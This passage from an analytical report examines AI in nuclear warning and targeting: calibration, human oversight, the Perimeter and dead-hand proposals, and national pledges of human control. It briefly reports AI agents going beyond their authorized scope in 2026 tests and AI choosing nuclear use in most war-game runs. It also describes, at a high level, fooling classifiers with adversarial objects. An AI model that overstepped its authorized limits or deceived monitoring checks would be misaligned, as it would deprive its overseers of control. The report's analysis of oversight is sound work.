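DIU's request for confidence scores makes sense only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90 percent of tracks scored near 0.9 turn out to be real. Testers can check this by grouping past tracks by score and counting how many in each group were real. If only 700 of 1,000 tracks with scores near 0.9 were real, the program is overconfident.

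Calibration depends on the mix of cases. Suppose developers train a program on equal numbers of real and false tracks, and it is perfectly calibrated on them. A score of 0.93 then means that the evidence favors "real" by 93 to 7, or about 13 to 1. In operation, false tracks outnumber real ones by 1,200 to 1. Combining the two ratios gives odds of about 90 to 1 against, so a track with this score has about a 1 percent chance of being real. The program hasn't malfunctioned, and developers can correct for the mix if they know it. However, the mix in a crisis could differ from the mix in a normal month by an unknown amount.

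Overconfidence also arises within the programs themselves. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks were more accurate than older ones but more overconfident, and that a simple adjustment to their confidence scores fixed most of the problem on ordinary test images. Two years later, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures with blur, noise and other distortion. As the distortion increased, the classifiers became less accurate and their confidence scores less trustworthy. Adjustments made on clean images worked poorly on distorted ones. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked better but didn't solve the problem.

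Those experiments used everyday pictures, not infrared tracks, and newer methods may do better. Still, the results suggest that the score is least reliable when the data look strange, which is when warning officers would rely on it most.

### An opponent who chooses the test

The 3/n rule assumes that cases arrive by chance, but an opponent who wants the software to fail will look for an input that defeats it. If a program fails on one input in a million and the opponent finds that input, the failure rate in the attack is 100 percent.

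Researchers have shown that physical objects can be designed to fool image classifiers. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues presented a 3D-printed turtle that a standard classifier identified as a rifle from most angles, though people could easily see it was a turtle. A missile is much harder to disguise because its motor has to produce a great deal of heat and its path has to obey physics, so the turtle result may not carry over directly. Using several kinds of sensor also makes deception harder, unless one program combines all their data and the opponent needs to fool only that program.

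Someone could try to deceive the software into raising a false alarm as well as into missing an attack. A third party, for example, might want to convince one nuclear state that another had fired at it. Testing for either requires hiring a capable team to attack the software and reporting how long the team took to succeed. It is encouraging if the team fails, but the result can't establish the software's failure rate, because a better-funded team might succeed next year.

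### Would AI give leaders more time?

The case for AI in missile warning rests partly on the errors the present system already makes. Stengel pointed out that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. If the software that sorts those tracks doesn't improve, the Space Force must either give operators more false tracks to review or make the system less sensitive and risk missing a faint missile. Agahi added that analysts in a crisis may be unable to process the growing volume of satellite and radar data quickly enough. Better filtering would let them spend more time on the few tracks that need attention.

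Officials go further and claim that AI gives people more time to decide. Mike Brown, then head of DIU, said that NORAD staff had about 12 minutes to make a decision if they thought an attack was coming over North American airspace, and that Pathfinder had "cut minutes off that", according to Air Force Times. He presumably meant that staff could assemble the picture faster, which left more of the 12 minutes for the decision. When Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on the prototype, the officer running Pathfinder could offer no metrics to show whether it had sped up the work. Brown may have had later figures, but nobody seems to have published them.

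His claim also concerns air defense. With a ballistic missile, much of the delay is physical, because software can't make the missile rise above a radar's horizon any sooner, and existing programs already calculate a track quickly. AI could save time mostly in the minutes after the alarm, when crews check their sensors and officers confer. Saving even two of those minutes would be valuable to the president. But in June 1980 the alert continued long after the command posts had recognized the error, so faster analysis would have to come with faster procedures for standing down.

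To test the claim, the Space Force could run a fixed version of a tool alongside the current system for a year, using live data but without letting it affect any alert. At the reported rates, the test would cover about 78,000 tracks, more than enough to measure how many false ones the tool removes, but only about 65 real events. Even if the tool missed none of those events, the test would show only that its miss rate is below about 5 percent, so the testers should also run the tool on every archived launch that wasn't used to train it.

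Exercises would have to show whether crews work faster with the AI tool. Testers could randomly assign crews to work with or without it and give them all the same scenarios. Some scenarios should include a missile type missing from the training data, a broken sensor, or a confident wrong answer from the tool, since automation bias will not show up if the tool is always right. Testers should measure the time each crew takes to reach the correct assessment, because a crew that is two minutes faster when the tool is right but believes it when it is wrong has not given anyone more time to decide.

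The exercises should include the senior officers who receive the assessment, because they decide how to use the minutes saved. They could wait for the radar to confirm a satellite warning, or they could ask the president to decide two minutes earlier on the same evidence as before.

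## Deciding which steps a machine may do alone

Test results show how often a tool is wrong. Whether to let it act without a person also depends on how much damage its errors would do and whether anything else would catch them.

### The argument from human error

The case for letting machines work alone usually begins with human weakness. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast discussion, the host Jordan Schneider said he would pick a driverless taxi over an average human driver every time. He expects AI agents to gather intelligence and choose targets better than "your sleep-deprived 25-year-old" within five or ten years. He didn't say that nobody should supervise them, but it is easy to take the extra step:

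1. People tire and make mistakes.
2. Machines do not tire.
3. Checking targets and warnings is data analysis.
4. Therefore machines should do it alone.

Tiredness does cause human error, as the evidence from nurses, pilots and missile crews shows, but it is only one cause. The analyst who noticed changes at the school in Minab did the job properly, but the note went into a separate system. A machine that read only the main database would have made the same mistake as the planners, even though it doesn't get tired.

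The second premise is true in a narrow sense. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, agree that rule-based programs often outperform operators because they work consistently and without a break. This holds under well-defined conditions, but outside them a program can fail suddenly and completely, which engineers call brittle failure. A supervisor can guess from the duty roster when an officer will be tired, but has no similar way to predict which cases the developers forgot.

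A checking program doesn't get tired, but its errors may not be independent of one another. Suppose, for illustration, that a target database contains 10,000 wrong records. An officer misses 2 percent of them, or 200, at random. A program misses only 1 percent, or 100, but they are all the same kind of case, such as a school on former military land.

| Who checks | Wrong records left |
|---|---|
| One officer | 200 |
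| The program, once or a thousand times | 100 |
| Two officers with unrelated misses | 4 |
| The program, then one officer | 2 |

The program does better than the officer on a single pass, but running it again doesn't help because it repeats the same misses. The last row is optimistic because an officer who follows a good program may get bored and miss far more than 2 percent. It also assumes that the officer has another source of information about the schools.

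In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Michael Depp and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security ask whether the United States should require two AI systems, with different algorithms and different training data, wherever it uses AI in nuclear operations. This would be better than running one system twice, but Knight and Leveson's students also worked separately and still made the same mistakes. There may also not be enough recordings of real missile launches to make two good training sets.

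The third premise is the weakest. Much of the work is data analysis, but some of it only looks like data analysis. Depp and Scharre give the example of a program that detects signs that a missile is being fueled. If the display reads "fueling", an analyst may look for more information. If it reads "preparing to launch", whoever wrote the label has already drawn a conclusion, and the analyst may not realize it.

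Data can't settle other questions. Schneider himself gave the example of a computer that calculates a 97 percent chance that a strike would kill Iran's supreme leader. The same computer couldn't predict with much confidence who would succeed him or whether unrest would follow. One of his guests on ChinaTalk, Pranay Vaddi, a former senior White House arms control official, accepted that AI agents would probably do better intelligence work than tired young analysts, but replied that using a nuclear weapon is still a political decision. If cold analysis were enough, he said, the United States could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago, without AI.

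Even if all three premises were true, they would be a reason to give the machine the work but not to remove the person. Hruby and Miller report that people and machines together are seen as more reliable than machines alone, though they warn that people don't always catch a machine's mistakes.

Only some steps in nuclear targeting are even roughly comparable to taxi trips. A taxi company can count crashes over millions of ordinary trips, and any one crash does limited damage.

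### Five questions about a step

The following questions are a synthesis of the evidence on targeting and warning, and no government uses them as an official test.

1. *Is there a known right answer to test against?* Without one, nobody can measure how often the machine is wrong, so a claim that it beats people is a guess.
2. *Can another method check the output in time?* The other method has to use different data or reasoning, and it has to finish before anyone acts on the output.
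3. *Can someone undo an error?* An analyst can correct a database entry next week. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile.
4. *Does the person know something the machine does not?* An officer who sees only the machine's display can add little by approving it.
5. *Which error is worse, a missed attack or a false one?* When planners are choosing targets, the equivalent is whether it is worse to accept a bad target or to hold back a good one. The answer determines which way the machine should lean when the evidence is unclear.

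Adding the answers up into a score would be a mistake, because one irreversible error can outweigh four reassuring answers. The answers can also weigh against keeping a person in a step. If the step has a known right answer, a second method to check it and plenty of time to fix errors, and the person has no extra information, a human signature mostly adds delay and false comfort.

Hruby and Miller sort the uses of AI by benefit, technical risk and effect on strategic stability, which is roughly how little reason nuclear states have to strike first. They rate AI for communications and decision support as relatively low in risk and probably stabilizing. They think AI that works with today's warning sensors also looks stabilizing if governments manage the risks. They would avoid automated retaliation altogether, and they favor a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology is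 better understood.

Hruby and Miller's scheme covers a risk that the five questions miss. A program that finds mobile missile launchers might have a testable right answer and a good second check, and still frighten a state with a small arsenal into planning to launch on warning. On decision support, though, the five questions lead to a harsher judgment than Hruby and Miller's "relatively low risk", which seems generous. A program that recommends responses to a nuclear crisis has no known right answers to learn from, and the president may have no time to get a second opinion.

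*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, focuses more on the AI system than on the step it would perform. It proposes testing each system for confident false statements, people's excessive trust in it, and vulnerability to attack. Its best suggestion is to run the tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, as they would be in real use. The memo also covers sabotage, which the five questions barely address. It would be sensible to ask first whether a step suits a machine at all, and then to run tests like these on the particular machine.

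*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, also offers five principles, including meaningful human control over nuclear decisions. That principle rules out letting a machine launch nuclear weapons alone. Applying the five questions takes longer and leads to the same answer, but they also help with the dozens of smaller steps for which "meaningful human control" is too vague to be a guide.

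### Three steps put to the test

| Question | Trajectory calculation | Target nomination | Attack verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known right answer? | Yes, for given inputs | For what a building is, but not for whether to strike it | For whether a rocket took off, but not for why |
| Another check in time? | Yes, a second program | Usually in peacetime, perhaps not in a crisis | Sometimes, if radar can detect the missile soon enough |
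| Can someone undo an error? | Yes, until launch | Yes, until launch | Yes, until leaders act on it |
| Does the person know more? | Rarely, except about the inputs | Often | Often |
| Which error is worse? | Accepting a bad path | Accepting a wrong target | Disputed |

Trajectory calculation is an easy step to leave to machines. They have done it alone for decades, and nobody seriously wants to return it to people. An officer's knowledge is useful at the start, when someone has to check that the coordinates are right.

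Target nomination is harder because it involves both facts and choices. A program could learn to recognize an airfield, and analysts could measure how often it was right, but whether to put the airfield on the list depends on guidance, law and the expected harm to civilians. Additions and removals may also need different rules. If a program wrongly suspends a target because the record is old, a planner can restore it the next morning, but if it wrongly adds a school, the mistake might go unnoticed until a missile hits the school. It would therefore be reasonable to let a program suspend a doubtful target without human approval, but never to let it add one. The exception is a crisis, when planners might not have time to restore a wrongly suspended target.

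States disagree about whether a false alarm or a missed attack is the worse error in attack verification. A government with missile submarines safely at sea can wait out a doubtful warning and still retaliate, but one whose few missiles might not survive a first strike has more to fear from failing to detect one. Hruby and Miller cite studies that found Chinese concern about missing an attack.

American officers don't all agree on how closely people should supervise detection either. Hruby and Miller report that General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North America, told Congress in February 2020 that missile detection should have a human on the loop instead of in it, because machines are faster. Whether that is wise depends on what "detection" includes. Software can safely sound an alert by itself if people still have to assess it before anything irreversible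 happens. It shouldn't cancel an alert by itself, because if the missile is real, no one will have time to recover from the mistake. It also shouldn't declare an attack confirmed, because it may lack a crucial fact, such as a letter from Norway about a research rocket.

Russia's system, as Hruby and Miller describe it, separates the alert from the duty officer's judgment of it. The alert goes automatically to the leadership, while the officer reports through another channel and can argue that the alert is an error and should go no further. An officer who misjudges a real attack therefore can't keep the alert from the leaders, but can still raise doubts without relying on the computer that produced it. The drawback is that leaders may see the alert before they hear those doubts.

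Hruby and Miller also point out that a human in the loop may find it hard to notice an error in AI results, or to work out an independent answer in the minutes available. If so, the answer to the second question is no, regardless of the organization chart. That is an argument for slowing the decision down where possible, though people sometimes use it to argue for removing the person instead.

### Perimeter

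Automated retaliation would go furthest in letting a machine act alone. The closest real example is Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War to guarantee a counterattack if an American strike killed its leaders. No public account of the system is conclusive.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe the sequence in *Out of the Loop*. Once someone switched the system on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found any, it checked its link to the leadership, and if the link was dead, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Depp and Scharre add that the system would wait a set time for a signal from senior commanders, and that the person receiving authority would be a relatively junior officer.

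Lowther and McGiffin (2019) make the system sound more mechanical in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They cite David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* for the claim that the system became "ultrafast and automated" once Soviet leaders gave the order. But Hruby and Miller report a widespread belief that a person must authorize the launch, and quote the researcher Petr Topychkanov as saying that automation in Soviet and Russian nuclear forces "has never replaced the human in the loop". Both descriptions could be accurate if a crew made the final decision and machinery then carried it out very quickly.

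The officer in the bunker could refuse, which no sensor can do, but he may not have been a real check. With headquarters silent, he might have had little to go on except the readings that had activated the system. He would have struggled to tell a destroyed government from a nuclear accident that had also cut the telephone lines.

Perimeter served a sensible purpose by giving leaders who trusted it less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, since retaliation would follow even if they waited and were killed. It also reacted to explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a few dots on a satellite display. According to Depp and Scharre, Russian officials called the system "combat ready" in 2011 and reported improvements in 2018. Depp and Scharre think it makes it easier for a nuclear catastrophe to happen by accident.

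Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on nuclear arms control and AI, gave ChinaTalk a different explanation for why Russia has such a system and the United States does not. He said Russian leaders don't trust their people to use the weapons, while American leaders are confident that their forces would obey. This may be part of the reason, but it doesn't fit well with a system that reportedly left the final decision to a junior officer.

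### An American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin caused a stir in August 2019 by proposing that the United States might need an automated system too. They argue that American leaders could run out of time to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, but land-based missiles take about 30 minutes and submarine missiles about 15. Lowther and McGiffin quote an engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes. They also worry about stealthy cruise missiles that follow winding, low-altitude routes and may escape detection.

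Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. AI would then detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. They acknowledge that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. That makes it much more dangerous than Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions and silence from Moscow. The American system would act on a warning, and warnings have been false many times.

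The original proposal for an American "dead hand" was more cautious than its critics sometimes suggest. It called AI "no panacea" and noted that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, which is not possible with nuclear war. It also considered three alternatives: forces that could better survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on good intelligence, and placing American weapons close enough to give an enemy as little time to respond as the United States would have. All three have drawbacks, and the proposal said that getting the country to face the problem mattered more than which option it chose. About five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, by the same writers in War on the Rocks, renewed the proposal, citing China's nuclear expansion, Russia's threats over Ukraine and North Korea's growing arsenal.

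The first replies to the proposal were blunt. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summarized it as giving AI "control over the launch button". O’Brien (2019) wrote in the subtitle of *Whither Skynet?* that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Depp and Scharre's reply was more useful. They argued that the United States can respond to faster weapons by making its own forces harder to destroy, which is also the first of Lowther and McGiffin's own alternatives. If enough weapons and commanders would survive an attack, the president doesn't have to decide in six minutes.

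The argument about time also has a gap. A stealthy cruise missile is dangerous mainly because sensors may not detect it, and deciding faster doesn't help if they don't. Better sensors might help, and perhaps better software to interpret their data, but the president could use both without handing the decision to a machine.

A fair comparison has to count the wars an automated launch system might start as well as those it might deter, since nobody could undo a mistaken launch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a surprise nuclear attack is 10 in 10,000 and that an automated response would halve it. If the system also has a 10 in 10,000 chance each year of launching when there is no attack, the total risk rises from 10 to 15 in 10,000. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it would fall to 6. Nobody knows the real values. The deterrent effect is a matter of opinion, and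 no feasible test could show that the failure rate was low enough.

The political scientist Nathan Orlando has defended human hesitation on similar grounds in the journal *Survival*. According to a summary by the Russian outlet RTVI, he argues that doubt, fear and caution keep deterrence stable, although he relies on the popular version of the Petrov story. He also concedes that attackers may be less likely to attack if they suspect that retaliation would be automatic and free of conscience. This is in tension with his conclusion that AI launch decisions would bring no security benefit.

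### Do automated threats work?

Orlando's concession is about how people react to threats. Schwartz and Horowitz tested a similar claim, though they were more interested in aggression than self-defense. A nuclear threat against another nuclear state is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A leader who hands the decision to a computer in effect gives up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

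In Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. After answering questions about this warning, participants read another in which he explicitly threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries. The explicit threat had two versions, one in which an AI system would launch if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack and one in which no machine was involved. In both, intelligence agencies confirm that the threat is real.

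The researchers ran the experiment three times in Britain. They showed each member of the public one of the two explicit threats, chosen at random, and showed each member of parliament both threats in random order. The second and third runs used milder wording and left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision.

| Participants | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Support for defying the threat | Fear of an accidental launch |
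|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that left the decision to people. In the first experiment, 20 percent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the other version.

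Explicit threats also changed opinions, whether or not a computer was involved. In the first experiment, the share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for defying the threat fell from 54 to 45 percent. Explicit threats also increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, so a government that made such a threat might face a better-armed opponent later.

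The result for the members of parliament is the most relevant, because they are closest to power, but it is also the oddest. In theory, automation works by making a threat more believable. The politicians found the two explicit threats almost equally believable, at 39.1 and 38.5 percent, but were still less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Either explanation could be right, but Schwartz and Horowitz proposed both after seeing the results. The difference was also small on the full seven-point scale, at 0.18 points.

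In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This summary doesn't reflect two of the null results in the table. Participants also had to accept that the machine was switched on, which a real government would have trouble proving. And answering a survey is very different from deciding whether to abandon an ally.

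Still, the experiments reveal a motive for automation unrelated to human error. A leader might hand the launch decision to a computer because nobody can reason with it, frighten it or talk it into waiting. The threat would be useful because an error could not be undone, which is also the best argument against automated retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems and think most leaders are unlikely to build them, but they think other states should prepare for the possibility.

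### Where the experts draw the line

Apart from Lowther and McGiffin, the American experts discussed here all want a person to decide whether to start using nuclear weapons, but they disagree about nearly every related question.

McGuire told ChinaTalk that the slogan "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong", because AI will greatly improve warning and detection. He would reserve the first decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. He thinks automating that decision would add a great deal of risk for very little gain, since the United States has planned for an attack on its leaders. After the first use, he says, "all bets are off", and AI might make many decisions, potentially even about using more weapons. He would also rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. Vaddi imagined that in 30 years a president might approve an overall plan and let autonomous systems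 carry out the individual strikes.

Their line is clear and probably enforceable, but it is too lax about what happens after the first weapon is used. A war that begins with one nuclear weapon could end there or go on to kill hundreds of millions of people. The second decision could matter more than the first, and whoever makes it will have to rely on damaged sensors and contradictory reports. Under those conditions, a program is least likely to perform as it did in tests. People would do badly too, but they could at least call the other side and ask for a ceasefire.

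Depp and Scharre are also hopeful about AI in early warning but worry more about what "human in the loop" will mean in practice. They ask whether it would be enough for an officer to pass an algorithm's recommendation to the president, or whether the officer must understand the data and form a separate judgment, and how much of the raw data people should see. They want the United States to rule out dead-hand systems explicitly, and they see value in a legal requirement because a future administration couldn't quietly drop it.

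Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, would give AI a role close to the president's decision but no authority. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he says AI should never determine courses of action or sets of targets, but he wants planners to use it to predict how an enemy would react. In his example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. A model estimates a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among several.

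Peters argues that if models can predict such reactions better than people, it is irresponsible not to use them. But it would be hard to show that they can, because there have been no comparable attacks on China to check his model against, whereas weather forecasters can check a 2 percent chance of rain against thousands of days. The model's numbers might be no better than an experienced analyst's hunch, while looking far more exact. He also cites the King's College London war games, in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated conflicts. That supports his refusal to let AI decide, but it should also make him wary of its forecasts. It would be safer to ask the model for enemy reactions the planners had overlooked, without percentages.

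Shanahan is the most cautious of the group, though he sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead safety and design. He thinks launch authority is the easy part, because everyone can see the danger and governments can prohibit it. He is more worried about small errors that pass from ordinary military systems into nuclear ones and grow as other programs build on them. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, even if the tool is unconnected to nuclear weapons.

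In a 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, Depp and Scharre said that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and other operations. Their comments seem to support Shanahan's concern, because he expects intelligence analysis to be one of the ways AI influences nuclear decisions without anyone choosing to let it.

Shanahan also singles out AI agents, programs that can take a series of actions across computer networks without approval for each one. He expects enforcing limits on them to be much harder than giving them a task. AI agents went beyond their authorized scope in several tests in 2026, so anyone who connects one to a military system should limit what it can physically reach rather than rely on the instructions it is given.

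## Keeping the human check effective

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons, though they have not all made the same promise. The Arms Control Association, which has compared the statements, lists none from Israel or North Korea.

### What governments have promised

At the August 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, the United Kingdom and France issued a joint paper promising human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning, intelligence and advice. Shanahan points out that the paper never mentions AI, so the promise presumably applies to older software too. But each government can decide for itself which actions are "critical", so a program that removes false missile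 tracks may or may not count.

According to Shanahan, the US State Department later put the same wording in the first draft of an international declaration on military AI, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The wording reappeared in a 2024 document from a summit in South Korea, which the three governments and Pakistan endorsed.

The November 2024 statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is narrower, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A program could issue the warning of an attack and draft the only response option without breaking that commitment, as long as a person made the decision.

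In Section 1638 of the US defense authorization act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" at a later step, when the military carries out decisions the president has already made. An act of Congress is harder to drop than a policy paper, but the wording "should not compromise" leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

In May 2026 the Trump administration told the NPT review conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of existing policy. But the statement drops, perhaps unintentionally, the earlier phrase "all actions critical to". Having one person somewhere in the informing process is a lower standard than human involvement in every critical action.

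| Statement | Informing the decision | Making the decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, 2022 | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Section 1638, passage on human action | No | Implied | Yes |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, for weapon systems |
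| India, 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Pakistan, through the 2024 summit document | Yes | Implied | Yes |

Russia reported that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", which could mean that humans are involved in every step or only the last. In 2024 it had opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't define them. That objection is fair, but international law doesn't define "decisive role" either.

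China's white paper says that people must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that weapon systems must be under human control. But a leader can be responsible for a decision that software has largely shaped. India said only that decisions about nuclear weapons will remain under human control. France's 2026 report refers to the 2022 commitment. A 2022 British strategy promises "human political control" of nuclear weapons at all times, whatever part AI plays.

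In 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, but such resolutions are recommendations and don't bind the nuclear states.

#### The talks of late 2026

In September 2026 the White House said that a new US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. There seems to be no public record of a formal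 round of talks that month.

President Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement he described covers conventional operations, which the Biden-Xi statement did not. But his account doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and "involved" is weaker than "control".

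The Chinese account is vaguer. China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. They said that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

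### Approval without control

Even if a president makes every decision, software can determine what information the president sees. American officers usually answer worries about AI by pointing to the president. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the Air Force said in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* that "there will always be a human making the decision", which is probably true.

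Suppose a satellite alarm during a crisis means, on its own, a 50 percent chance of a real attack. A radar that should be able to detect a missile by now has detected nothing, and it misses only one real attack in ten. A commander who knows both facts should lower that estimate to about 9 percent. If a program ranks the radar report as unimportant and leaves it off the main screen, the commander will still believe the chance is 50 percent. The program's ranking therefore affects the commander's estimate even though the commander is in the loop and nobody has given the program any authority.

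Software can also narrow the choice of responses. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that algorithms will give commanders under pressure menus of options that leave out more creative solutions. For example, a president shown only three strike options can choose freely among them without considering a phone call.

Shanahan's main point in a September 2026 speech was that handing AI the power to launch may not be the greatest danger. AI could do more harm by changing the information around a decision, speeding the decision up, influencing what commanders believe and taking more and more actions for them. Much of this AI would be in conventional command systems and surveillance platforms, which a pledge about nuclear weapons doesn't obviously cover.

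He also distinguished nuclear command, which is the exercise of authority, from the hardware and software that make it possible. Advanced AI can affect both, in different ways. A promise that only the president will decide protects the exercise of authority but does very little to address the effects of AI on the hardware and software.

In his 2025 article, Shanahan warned that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. He therefore wants officials to trace AI's possible influence in advance, including any that comes through conventional systems, and to tell senior leaders which effects are most likely and which are most dangerous.

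Shanahan is giving a judgment, and there is no public case in which AI has distorted a nuclear assessment. But false information has reached military decision-makers before, without any machine having authority to fire. At Minab, people approved a strike based on a wrong label, and in 1980 a faulty chip put false missiles on a commander's display.

The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) similarly argued that the main international initiatives don't adequately address AI that supports decisions. A War on the Rocks article goes further, claiming that keeping AI from seizing control of the weapons would barely lower the risk of an unintended launch. This slightly understates the value of the pledges. They would rule out the automated American response that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, which is worthwhile even if such a system is unlikely to be built.

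### Safeguards and what they cost

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. There is little public evidence on how well particular safeguards would work in a nuclear command center, so the case for them rests mostly on past failures and results from other fields.

#### What the officer sees

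Access to raw sensor data protects against a program that hides or corrupts evidence, and it worked in the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The main drawback is that the data takes attention to interpret, and a president with a few minutes can't study radar returns. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

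It would be better to give the raw data to a few trained analysts at a separate post and let them speak directly to the senior officers. They could also examine a random sample of what the program filters out each day. This would require more staff, and the analysts would need regular practice with raw data or they would lose the ability to read it.

A second system built differently protects against faults in the first if it gets its data by another route. It doesn't have to be another large AI model, since a simple comparison program would have caught the faulty chip in 1980. A second system costs money to build, certify and maintain, and it will sometimes disagree with the first. If each system raises a false alarm on 1 percent of quiet days, independently of the other, officers will face a false alarm from at least one of them on about 2 percent of those days.

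Displaying uncertainty helps keep people from mistaking a guess for a fact. A percentage is only part of this, and sometimes the least useful part. The display could show when someone last compared a target record with an image, which sensors are out of order, and how many separate sources support a claim. Three intelligence reports that all repeat one intercepted phone call should count as one source. The display could also mark anything that AI has written or summarized.

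Showing doubts about the records takes up space and time, and people may learn to ignore them. If nearly every record carries a yellow warning, an officer learns almost nothing from it. The designers would have to decide which doubts are serious enough to interrupt someone, and test those choices too.

#### The people on watch

Limits on shifts address sleep loss and declining attention during long watches. They require many officers because someone must occupy the seat for all 168 hours of the week. If an officer can spend 32 hours a week on watch after leave and training, one seat needs five or six officers. If two officers share the watch and swap every half hour, the seat needs ten or eleven. More handovers also create more chances to forget to pass on news, such as a notice about a research rocket.

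Planted test errors address the boredom of looking for something that almost never appears. Airports already do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screener it was a test. Some experimental evidence supports this kind of practice. Wolfe and colleagues found that short sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people miss fewer targets when these became rare again.

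Somebody could forget to remove a planted error, so for target data, supervisors could plant errors in a copy of the database that has no connection to a weapon. They should never put a simulated attack into a live warning display, as the false alarm of November 1979 showed. Warning crews would have to take such tests in a simulator, where they know they are being tested, so the results will reflect their best performance.

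Unless officers record their overrides, nobody learns whether the officer or the program was right. Each time an officer rejects a program's output, the officer would write down the reason, and a reviewer would later add what turned out to be true. Developers could use the records to fix the program.

Officers may stop overriding if they think recorded overrides will damage their careers. The cheating at Malmstrom makes this a serious concern. The people who study overrides should therefore not decide promotions, and an override that was reasonable at the time should not count against an officer, even if it turned out to be wrong.

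#### When the person and the machine disagree

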